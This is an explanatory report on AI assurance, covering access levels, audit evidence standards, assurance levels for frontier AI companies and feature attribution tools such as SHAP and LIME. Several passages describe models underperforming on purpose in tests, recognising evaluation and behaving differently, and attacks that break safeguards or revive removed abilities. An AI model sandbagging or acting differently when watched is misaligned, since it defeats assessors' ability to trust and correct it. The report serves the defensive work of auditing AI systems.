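# Tools for Seeing Inside AI Systems for Assurance: What Assurers Need, How It Is Extracted and How to Report It

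## What is AI assurance, and why would it look inside a system?

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence about an AI system so that other people can justifiably rely on a stated claim about it. The claim may be narrow, such as that a lender's scoring model is equally accurate for applicants in two regions, or broad, such as that a chatbot will not help anyone make a weapon. The people who rely on the claim usually cannot check it themselves. A hospital that buys diagnostic software rarely has the staff or access to examine its inner workings, and its patients are even less able to do so.

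The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation. Accountants define it more narrowly. Under the Australian standard, excerpted in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), a practitioner gathers "sufficient appropriate evidence" and expresses a conclusion meant to increase the confidence of users "other than the responsible party". Assurance therefore involves someone who answers for the system, someone who examines it and someone who depends on the result. The practitioner also needs agreed criteria to measure against because, as the UK government puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

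### Testing, evaluation and audit

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Evaluation is broader: *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses the term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. It reserves "verification" for confirming whether one specific claim is true. It uses "audit" for a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, done to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

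Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw the line elsewhere. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they hold that an audit is punitive and examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also covers the process that produced those outcomes, continues through the system's whole life and aims at improvement. By that definition, much of what Brundage and colleagues call auditing (staff interviews, governance reviews, monitoring over several years) is assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the same thing. Accountants usually treat audit as one kind of assurance. The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013), for example, is subtitled "Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*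 (2025) likewise treats auditing as one specialism within a future assurance profession. Treating audit as a part of assurance is the most workable of these options. A test result contributes to assurance once somebody has judged which claim it supports and told the people who depend on that claim.

### Who the assurers are

An assurer is anyone who does this work: an internal auditor, a third-party auditor or evaluator, or a regulator's inspector.

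Internal auditors work for the company that built or uses the system, and they often face the decision of whether to release it. They tend to have the best access but the least independence. Brundage and colleagues do not regard internal audit alone as credible assurance, and describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

Third-party assurers are outsiders whose work mainly informs purchases, because a buyer can rely on one shared assessment instead of attempting its own. They also inform releases. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before deployment and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of ten governments including the European Union's, calls third-party evaluators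 crucial to trusted adoption. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, is more cautious. It writes in a technical report that third-party assessments "may help" to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". The work also extends beyond famous chatbots. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool that tags business documents and on another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance.

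Inspectors act for a regulator. They may have to decide whether a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on the market, which is in effect a licensing decision, or find out what happened after something went wrong. These two jobs require different knowledge. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a guide for safety-critical fields, says that one project may need to explain an accident afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot tolerate any accident and so needs to predict how the system will behave.

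### What there is to see inside

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Given the unfinished sentence "The bank refused the loan because", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This sentence might become six tokens, one per word. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, often several thousand long.

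These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a fixed series of arithmetic operations that turns every list into a new list of the same length, mixing in numbers from earlier tokens. The list that a layer computes for one token is an activation. Early in the stack, the activation for "because" typically reflects little more than the word itself. Dozens of layers later, it must also depend on "bank", "refused" and "loan", because the final step uses only that list to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible continuation. Here "the" and "of" will score high and "giraffe" low. The program picks a token according to the scores, adds it to the sentence and starts again.

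The weights are the numbers in the recipe, billions of them in a large model. Training sets them by nudging them again and again until the predictions improve. After that they stay put from one sentence to the next, whereas the activations are different for every sentence. In symbols, the activation $h$ for token $t$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_{l,t} = F(h_{l-1,1}, \ldots, h_{l-1,t};\, W_l)$$

where $F$ is the layer's arithmetic and $W_l$ its weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so the program's source code, which contains $F$ but not $W_l$, reveals rather little about what the model will do.

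A loan-scoring model takes in figures such as income and missed payments and produces a score. Some of these models are layered neural networks and others are much simpler, but all have internal numbers that an assurer with the right access could inspect.

### Kinds of access

The standard vocabulary comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI and added the term "outside-the-box" access for everything an assurer might learn about a system without touching it. The paper's definition of white-box access uses the terms "gradient" and "fine-tuning". A gradient is a calculation of how the output would shift if each internal number, or each input, changed slightly. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that alters the weights.

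| Access | What the assurer sees or does | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs, reads outputs | Test sets; attacks by hand or by trial and error |
| Gray-box | Also sees some internals, such as token probabilities or selected activations | Searches for failures with those numbers as a guide |
| White-box | Sees all weights, activations and gradients; can fine-tune | Attacks that follow the gradient; study of internal computation; a search for dormant abilities |
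| Outside-the-box | Reads documents, code, training data and internal test results; talks to staff | Better-aimed tests; tracing a fault to a decision in development |

The term "gray-box" covers a range of access. Casper and colleagues speak of "many corresponding shades of grey", and Brundage and colleagues extend the term to a model's written reasoning and samples of internal logs, so an assurer who claims gray-box access should name the internals. The two groups also classify training data differently. Brundage and colleagues put it under white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it under outside-the-box access. Access to staff belongs in the last row of the table. Brundage and colleagues list interviews with executives and process owners, attendance at meetings and even casual conversations as sources of information.

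Outside-the-box access can be very useful on its own. For example, an assurer who learns that people from one narrow group produced the training examples has a better idea of which biases to test for.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ different six-token inputs, and real inputs run to thousands of tokens. Without further assumptions, no finite set of queries can guarantee anything about how a system handles inputs that were not tested.

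The usual assumption is that tests resemble real use, which lets an assurer bound the failure rate from a sample. If an assurer draws $n$ inputs at random from real use and sees no failure, the true failure rate $p$ is, with 95% confidence, below the value that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or roughly $3/n$. Ten thousand clean tests therefore put the rate under 0.03%. At ten million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 3,000 failures daily. The bound also does not hold if someone picks inputs in order to cause trouble. Most of those $10^{28}$ strings are gibberish, but Casper and colleagues point out that algorithms with white-box access find gibberish that breaks a model's safeguards, and that human testers would be very unlikely to find it. Attacks built this way on openly available models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were closed.

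A system may also behave differently under test. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Researchers have since come to worry about evaluation awareness as well, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it and may change how it behaves. The term need not imply consciousness, only that the model's computation separates test-like inputs from ordinary ones and that its output depends on the difference. Brundage and colleagues expect strategically poor performance to become more likely as systems grow more capable. If that happens, adding tests of the same sort will not help, since each new test shares the feature that triggers the altered behaviour. An assurer would need either tests that look exactly like real use or some view of the computation itself.

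A system can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Casper and colleagues note that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. For example, a lending model might use postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, but the effect might happen to cancel out in the test sample. The results would then look fair until the lender expanded to another city. Apollo Research (2024), an evaluation organisation whose staff helped to write the paper, argues in its summary of the paper that good behaviour is more reassuring when the assurer also knows that sound reasons produced it.

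Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of internal evidence with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an assurer wants to know whether a model will treat self-declared conservatives and liberals differently. Transcripts can only supply examples. If a classifier could not predict the user's declared politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to them. The logic is good, but the example makes the method look better than it is. A capable language model's activations will very likely encode what the user has just said, so the classifier will usually succeed, and its success does not establish that the model uses the information. If the classifier fails, it may only have been too weak to detect the information.

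### The case against

AI systems cause harm through their behaviour. An applicant who is unjustly refused is harmed by the refusal, not by the activation that preceded it, so on this view an assurer should measure refusals. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which lobbied the European Union in 2021 with the claim that there would always be better methods, such as input/output auditing, than "direct access to source code". They call the claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right about source code, for the reason given above, but it does not address the case for access to weights and activations. The more general argument for measuring behaviour still holds, because much regulation concerns outcomes (the UK government describes its own approach as focused on outcomes rather than the technology), and where a system does one task for a stable population, a large, unbiased sample of its decisions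 may settle the matter with less effort than any study of its insides.

The evidence is also hard to read. In a model with 50 layers and activations of 5,000 numbers, the six tokens of the sentence about the bank yield 1.5 million numbers, none of them labelled. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting these numbers are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled up a thorough analysis from simple tasks to whole models. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still placed comprehensive work of this kind at an assurance level (a grade of confidence in an audit's conclusion) that they considered not yet feasible. A wrong reading can do damage, because a board may be more impressed by a picture of a model's internals than it should be.

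Companies' objections are mostly about secrecy. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a thief could remove the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add privacy law, export controls and the risk that an auditor with several clients will pass one company's secrets to another. The UK government reports that firms may withhold information from assurers to protect commercial confidentiality, and that some fear sharing too much would compromise their security.

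Casper and colleagues answer that assurers can examine weights without taking them away. A company might let them submit analyses that run on its own servers, which they call "de facto white-box" access, or have them work in a secure room on site. Nuclear inspection also takes place on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A small subset of the weights is probably safe to share, but the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the model. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used sealed-off computing hardware to protect each side's secrets, but only on small systems outside production. The security objection is therefore more about how to arrange access than whether to grant it, though the arrangements remain mostly unproven for the largest models. The objection doesn't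 apply to models whose weights are already public.

### Access, explanation and evidence

Both sides of this dispute tend to run together access to a system's internals, an explanation of them, and evidence for a claim.

Suppose a lender claims that its model does not use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, and hands over the weights. The assurer now has access and knows nothing new about the claim. Some weeks later an analyst reports that income and missed payments drive most scores. That is an explanation, possibly a true one, but it may leave out the very cases in which postcode matters. Whether it counts as evidence depends on a comparison. A finding $E$ supports a claim $C$ only so far as

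$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)} > 1,$$

that is, so far as the assurer would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. If the analyst's method would have produced much the same report for a model that did exploit postcode, the ratio is close to 1 and the report adds almost nothing, however deep the access behind it.

Each of the three can also occur without the others. Someone with no internal access can ask a chatbot to explain its answer, though Casper and colleagues note that such explanations tend not to match the model's actual reasoning. An assurer with white-box access can fine-tune a model on a few harmful examples and bring back an ability that the developer claimed to have removed. That is strong evidence against the claim, and getting it does not require understanding the model's activations. A fair part of the case that Casper and colleagues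 make rests on methods like this, including stronger attacks, which need internal access but produce more evidence about behaviour.

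## What do assurers need to know about a system, and when?

Accountants require "sufficient appropriate evidence". In the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, the general standard for assurance work, sufficiency is the quantity of evidence and appropriateness is its quality. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition of the companion standard on audit evidence (ISA 500), divides quality into relevance and reliability. IAASA also cautions that more evidence may not compensate for poor evidence.

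Assurers of AI systems also worry about whether the information will arrive in time and whether anybody will understand it. The accounting standards touch on both, though less directly.

### Relevance, reliability, timing and intelligibility

Evidence is relevant when it has a logical connection to the claim being tested, and it may help detect errors in one direction but not the other. IAASA gives the example of a company's unpaid bills. An auditor can check the recorded bills to test whether the company has overstated them, but has to look at later payments or suppliers' statements to find bills missing from the records.

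Internal evidence has the same asymmetry. Suppose an analyst lists forty concepts as represented in a lending model's activations. Checking the list establishes whether the model represents each of those concepts. It does not test the claim that the model doesn't represent ethnicity at all, because the list may have missed it. Many of the most important claims are negative claims like this one.

Audit evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the organisation under audit, if the auditor obtained it directly and if it is an original rather than a copy or conversion. So activations that an assurer records while running the model are more reliable evidence than a developer's chart of the same activations. A machine-written summary of the activations is also less reliable than the assurer's own recording, because the assurer then depends on how well the conversion worked.

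The developer's own researchers will often have done the analysis. Auditors call such a person a "management's expert". ISA 500 requires auditors to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the work, and judge whether it suits the claim. An assurer who cannot follow the method fails the requirement to understand the work, however eminent the researcher.

ISA 500 describes a problem similar to evaluation awareness. An auditor who watches staff count stock learns only how they count on that day, and IAASA notes that being observed may affect how people do the job.

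Auditors use professional judgement to decide whether they have enough evidence, considering the timeliness of reporting and the balance of benefit and cost. The time limit is stricter for an AI release, because an analysis that arrives a week after the release vote cannot inform it, though it may support a recall.

ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be understandable and available to the people who will use the report. This requirement applies to the criteria and not to each piece of evidence, but a finding will not help a board if nobody can connect it to understandable criteria. For example, the finding that "the 4,012th number in layer 30 is high in 3% of refusals" becomes usable once someone has established what that number tracks and how much of it would breach the lender's policy.

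The IAASB, the international board behind these standards, is revising ISA 500. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) contains a new definition of audit evidence for the digital environment and stronger requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the fourth quarter of 2027. The board chose principles over technology-specific rules, so it is unlikely to explain how to weigh a model's activations as evidence.

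### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants also distinguish conclusions by how much confidence they carry. Reasonable assurance ends in a positive opinion, while limited assurance rests on less work and ends in a weaker statement about whether the practitioner noticed anything that suggests a material error. Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to the leading AI companies with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. In the table below, each level includes the access from the levels below it, and the group attaches "very high uncertainty" to its loose cost estimates.

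| Level | Duration and cost | Access added | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; 300,000–600,000 US dollars | Black-box use of several model versions, with written reasoning and token scores; safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
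| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about 1 million US dollars or more | Gray-box use of key systems, with all safeguards removable; sample logs; records of computing use; some training data; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million US dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
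| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million US dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of weights and deployment settings; short-notice visits by several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, make limited attempts to break the safeguards, review documents and interview key staff. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, attack the system more thoroughly and check whether staff follow the written procedures. AAL-3 adds automated monitoring of the models and of computing use, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, they also verify hardware, destroy sample chips to look for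 tampering and offer bounties to whistleblowers.

Auditors first make substantial use of internal evidence at AAL-2. They use gray-box access to investigate sandbagging (deliberately poor performance on tests) and other behaviour that tests alone may miss. They also develop statistical signatures of a model to confirm that the company deploys the same model they examined. AAL-3 adds white-box access and "comprehensive interpretability research", the study of what the model's internal numbers represent and do.

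The boundary between black-box and gray-box access is unclear. Brundage and colleagues place token scores and written reasoning within AAL-1 and call the access black-box, although Casper and colleagues would count token probabilities as gray-box. The entry at AAL-3 is also vague, because an auditor can say when a sample of evaluations has been reproduced but would find it hard to say what result would complete a comprehensive study of a model's internals. Moving from AAL-3 to AAL-4 adds little understanding of the model, since most of the extra effort goes into establishing that the weights, logs and machines shown to the auditors are the real ones.

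In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 was possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 with heavy investment, but were very uncertain about both. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. If companies and auditors follow this advice, most conclusions about the largest models will for now rest on behaviour, documents and interviews, with evidence from model internals used to check a few specific points.

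The scheme fits a small lender badly. A scoring model with thirty inputs may be simple enough for one analyst to examine completely in the few weeks that AAL-1 allows. White-box access then takes little work, but it does not provide high assurance, because the lender could still hand over the wrong version of the model.

### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

An audit can be correct about what it examined and still mislead if someone treats a partial or simplified object of study as enough to judge the system or the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

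Portfolio blindness occurs when auditors examine only a company's most visible system. They might establish that its public chatbot is well controlled while its staff use an unaudited internal research model with far broader permissions.

Configuration drift means that the system in use differs from the one audited, either because it changed after the audit or because the two never matched. A company can alter the risk considerably without changing the model's weights, for example by letting the model run code or by relaxing a safety filter's threshold.

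The third kind, non-compositional safety, arises because safe components can form an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but carry it out when a larger program splits the job into steps that each look harmless. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low.

Boundary mismatch is a security problem. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring while leaving the stored weights less protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two AI companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

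Internal evidence is particularly prone to the first two errors because it comes from one set of weights and the inputs the analyst used. Suppose an analyst shows that a model's activations carry no separate signal for test-like inputs. That result does not cover the version the company fine-tuned for a bank a week later. It also may not hold if the hidden instructions that precede every conversation change, since activations depend on all the preceding text.

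AAL-1 rules out only some of these errors, AAL-2 adds a check that the audited and deployed systems match, and by AAL-3 only a narrow, well-defined set of errors could remain. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole is the best unit of analysis, even when an audit focuses on one component. That is persuasive for a developer with dozens of models, some of them secret. A hospital buying a single diagnostic tool has less use for an opinion on the vendor's entire portfolio, but it does need to know that somebody tested the version it is buying.

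### How long a finding lasts

Parts of an AI company change at different speeds, and Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the faster-changing parts more often. Governance, safety culture and security practices change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough. Each training run, release or incident should trigger its own review. Settings and user behaviour can change at any time, so automated monitoring should raise an alert when a system departs from what the auditors approved.

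A simple model shows why the speeds matter. Suppose that changes serious enough to overturn a conclusion arrive independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day. The probability that the conclusion still holds $t$ days later is

$$P(\text{still valid after } t \text{ days}) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If such a change comes once a month on average, a conclusion has roughly a 25% chance of still being true after the six weeks it might take to write up and publish. If one comes every two years on average, the chance is 94%. The formula is only a rough guide because real changes cluster around launches, but it explains why one annual report cannot cover both a board's oversight procedures and a chatbot's filters.

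Ordinary internal audits are less frequent than major AI model releases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, report that auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months, while major models are released roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit completed on release day would describe the newest model for about 30% of the following year.

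Auditing more often has drawbacks. Quarterly reviews take safety engineers away from their work for interviews and document requests. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, which is 38% to 51% of the time between releases. Continuous auditing spares staff most of the interviews and document requests, but it needs specialist skills and expensive infrastructure, and someone has to audit the automated system itself. Gomez and colleagues would keep the annual cycle for governance and stable controls, audit models and the fastest-changing controls more often when risk justifies it, and automate system monitoring where possible.

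A certificate should expire if the conclusions behind it no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model, and define what counts as a material change. When such a change occurred, the auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had completed a review. Companies would give notice of planned changes. Aviation already has a similar rule, which requires an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change to apply to amend its approval.

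The weak point is the definition of a "material" change. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but the AI field has not agreed on how large a change in ability should trigger recertification. If the threshold is too low, certificates lapse with every minor correction and buyers learn to ignore the lapses. If it is too high, configuration drift becomes a problem again.

As a starting point, when a model's weights change, assurers should stop relying on earlier findings about its internals until someone repeats the measurements. This can be quick if a script does the measuring, but slow if the finding took weeks of expert interpretation. An assurer choosing between two methods of similar quality therefore has reason to prefer the one that is easier to repeat.

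### What assurers ask for and what they can demand

Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information their work requires. Gomez and colleagues divide that information into four types. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, shows what the company intends. Procedural information describes how the controls should work, and operational information (interviews, incident records, walkthroughs) shows whether they do. Technical information includes weights, logs, test results and infrastructure details. Without it, model-level assurance is impossible and system-level assurance is much weaker.

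In the group's illustrative list of evidence, the test for model weights is to check cryptographically that the version in production is the version that passed the safety evaluation. Much of the demand for internals in internal audit is for this kind of identification, which doesn't require interpreting activations.

Gomez and colleagues would give only technical specialists access to the weights, and only in a secure room. If even this is impossible, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion.

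Third parties have no comparable entitlement. The UK government found in its roadmap of September 2025 that assurance providers often struggle to get what they need, and it listed five kinds of information:

- requirements that set the boundaries of a system's function and use
- inputs such as training data, and outputs
- the algorithm behind the model, and the model's parameters (its weights)
- arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing the system
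- documents on management and governance

Secrecy is one reason for the shortage of information, but the roadmap also mentions firms that put commercial delivery first or do not know what risks their systems pose. Some firms have no established way of recording the information, so an assurer would get nothing from them even with every legal right to it. Uncertainty about what an assurer needs can also lead a client to hand over more than is necessary.

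In its roadmap, the UK government planned to have a consortium of professional bodies and other organisations map the information that each type of assurance service requires. The government accepted that this will differ by service, from documents alone to full white-box access. The map would inform guidelines on what clients should expect to share from the start. The roadmap gave no date for the guidelines and left how to get firms to follow them to a later stage.

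The law mostly gives access to public authorities and to bodies acting under their supervision. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Some high-risk systems need an outside body's approval before sale. Annex VII allows that body to request the trained model and its relevant parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Neither provision gives access to an assurer that a hospital or bank has hired privately.

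According to Gomez and colleagues, commitment 8 of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to decide and document who is responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk (roughly, the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause). The results must go to the board or its equivalent. The company can choose employees or outsiders to do the assessment, and the commitment places no direct obligation on an external assurance provider.

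An assurer still learns something from a refusal. IAASA counts the absence of information as audit evidence in some cases, such as when managers decline to make a statement the auditor requested. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. Such inferences give the company a reason to cooperate, but they cannot replace the missing measurement.

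### From a claim to a request

There is no agreed list of what an assurer should request, so the assurer has to work it out from the claim and the decision that depends on it. The table does this for five claims, with illustrative lead times.

| Claim | Question about internals | Evidence that would answer it | When the decision needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lending model does not use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity | Does postcode move the score, and does it do so differently for different ethnic groups? | The contribution of each input to a sample of refusals; scores recomputed with only the postcode changed | A month before the lender decides whether to expand to a second city, to leave time for retraining |
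| The chatbot does not underperform on purpose in safety tests | Do its activations separate tests from ordinary use, and does its performance depend on the difference? | A classifier trained on activations; test results with and without that signal suppressed | Two weeks before the release vote |
| Training has removed the model's ability to give weapons advice | Is the ability gone from the weights, or only dormant? | Test results after a short round of fine-tuning intended to bring it back | Before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards |
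| The update has fixed the fault behind last month's incident | Has the computation behind the fault changed, or only the answers to the reported prompts? | The same internal measurement on the old and new versions, using fresh inputs | Before the service resumes |
| Customers are using the model that passed the audit | Are the two sets of weights identical? | Matching cryptographic fingerprints, with a log of the settings in use | On release day and after every update |

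Some of this evidence would be much stronger than the rest. Matching fingerprints establish that two files are the same, though the settings around the files need a separate check. A failed attempt to revive a weapons ability is weaker evidence, since a better attempt might have succeeded. If the classifier for test-like inputs finds nothing, that is weaker still, because it may have missed the signal.

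The incident claim also depends on records made before anyone knew they would matter. If the company has deleted the faulty version, the comparison is impossible. Under ISA 500, financial auditors may have to ask a client to retain electronic information before it can no longer be retrieved. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar case in a sample audit finding, in which a company purged conversation data under its normal retention rules before investigators could examine it.

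Assurers may need to request access well before a release decision. For the chatbot claim, suppose the release vote is on 30 June. The developer should have two weeks to correct factual errors and respond, so the findings are due on 16 June. If the safety tests with the signal suppressed take three weeks, they must begin by 26 May. Training and checking the classifier takes two weeks, so that work must start by 12 May. Arranging secure access takes another two weeks, so the assurer must request it by 28 April. That is 63 days before the vote, more than half of a 110-day release cycle.

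In late April the developer may well still be training the model. The assurer would then have to start on an earlier saved copy of the weights and repeat the main measurements on the final copy. If the developer finishes training on 10 June, the assurer has six days to check whether a classifier built in May still works on the final weights.

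## How can an auditor tell which inputs drove a decision?

Lenders, employers and hospitals use scoring models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, suit a job or fall ill again. The inputs to these models have names, such as income or blood pressure, unlike the numbers in an activation, but an auditor still cannot see how the model combined them. If an applicant with a low income, two missed payments and a short credit history gets a poor score, any of these could be the main reason, or the score might be poor only because all three occur together.

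Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs, or features, according to how much each contributed. Most tools that do this for scoring models send the model altered inputs and read the resulting scores, so an auditor needs only black-box access to use them.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Suppose a lending model scores an applicant 50 when it has no information about them. The score is 60 with only their income, 40 with only their debt, and 45 with both. Together, the two facts lower the score by 5 points, but each one's share of that change depends on which is added first.

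| Order | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Debt first | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| Average | +7.5 | −12.5 | −5 |

Neither order has a better claim than the other, so the Shapley value is the average over both. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to share out the winnings of a team game among players who contribute unequally. With $n$ inputs, the value for input $i$ is

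$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model knows only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline.

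The average can hide an interaction. Income adds 10 points without the debt figure and 5 with it, so the average of 7.5 matches neither case. On their own, the effects of income (+10) and debt (−10) would cancel out. The remaining 5-point loss comes from combining the two inputs, and the Shapley value assigns half of it to each.

A real model cannot leave the debt field blank, and the formula needs a score for every possible group of inputs, which means about a billion groups for thirty inputs. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a widely used approximation. It fills each missing input with values from other applicants, averages the scores and usually works from a sample of the groups. For models built from decision trees, faster algorithms can avoid the sampling.

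An auditor should ask how the tool fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. If it draws debts at random from all applicants, it may test the model on implausible people, such as a student with a company director's mortgage. If it draws only from applicants who resemble this one on the known inputs, it may give credit to an input that the model does not use. For example, if a model uses income but not postcode, SHAP would still give postcode some of the credit because knowing the postcode changes the likely income. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that the lender had broken its promise not to use postcode.

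The inputs that appear to have driven a decision also depend on the baseline the applicant is compared with. US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) explains that, to identify those reasons, a lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. An income slightly above average counts in the applicant's favour when the baseline is all applicants, but could be a reason for refusal when the baseline is people who scored at or just above the pass mark.

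### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one applicant with a simple formula. It creates many altered copies of the applicant, has the model score them, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the scores, giving the closest copies the most influence. In symbols, it picks the coefficients $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_k w_k \Bigl( f(z_k) - b_0 - \sum_j b_j z_{k,j} \Bigr)^2$$

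where $z_k$ is the $k$-th copy, $f(z_k)$ the model's score for it and $w_k$ a weight that shrinks with distance from the real applicant. Suppose the coefficient for debt is −2 points per £1,000. That describes people close to this applicant, and the model may treat someone with twice the debt quite differently. LIME also reports how well its formula fits the nearby scores, but *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cautions that a good fit does not mean a second run would give the same explanation.

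A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. If $x$ is the applicant and $c$ the pass mark, the tool looks for the $x'$ that minimises the distance $d(x, x')$ with $f(x') \ge c$. With a pass mark of 50, our applicant is 5 points short, so £2,500 less debt would be enough if LIME's slope holds that far. Which change is smallest depends on how the tool compares, say, pounds of debt with years in a job. The change may also be impossible. For example, a medical model might have classed a patient as low risk if they were ten years younger, which explains the score but does not help the patient.

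All of these methods are local, meaning each explains one decision. In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward contrasts them with global methods, which describe the whole model. One global method, permutation importance, shuffles one input's values among all the applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

| Method | Audit question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How far did each input move this score from a stated baseline? | Debt took off 12.5 points |
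| LIME | Which inputs does the score respond to for people close to this one? | Each extra £1,000 of debt costs about 2 points |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different for the decision to change? | £2,500 less debt |
| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this input overall? | Accuracy falls sharply when debts are shuffled |

An auditor handling a complaint usually needs one of the first three. Local explanations of a few cases are a poor substitute for a global view when an auditor is deciding whether to approve the whole model.

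### A test on credit models

Blattner and colleagues carried out their evaluation for FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, with researchers from Stanford University. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools in consumer lending. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's charitable arm.

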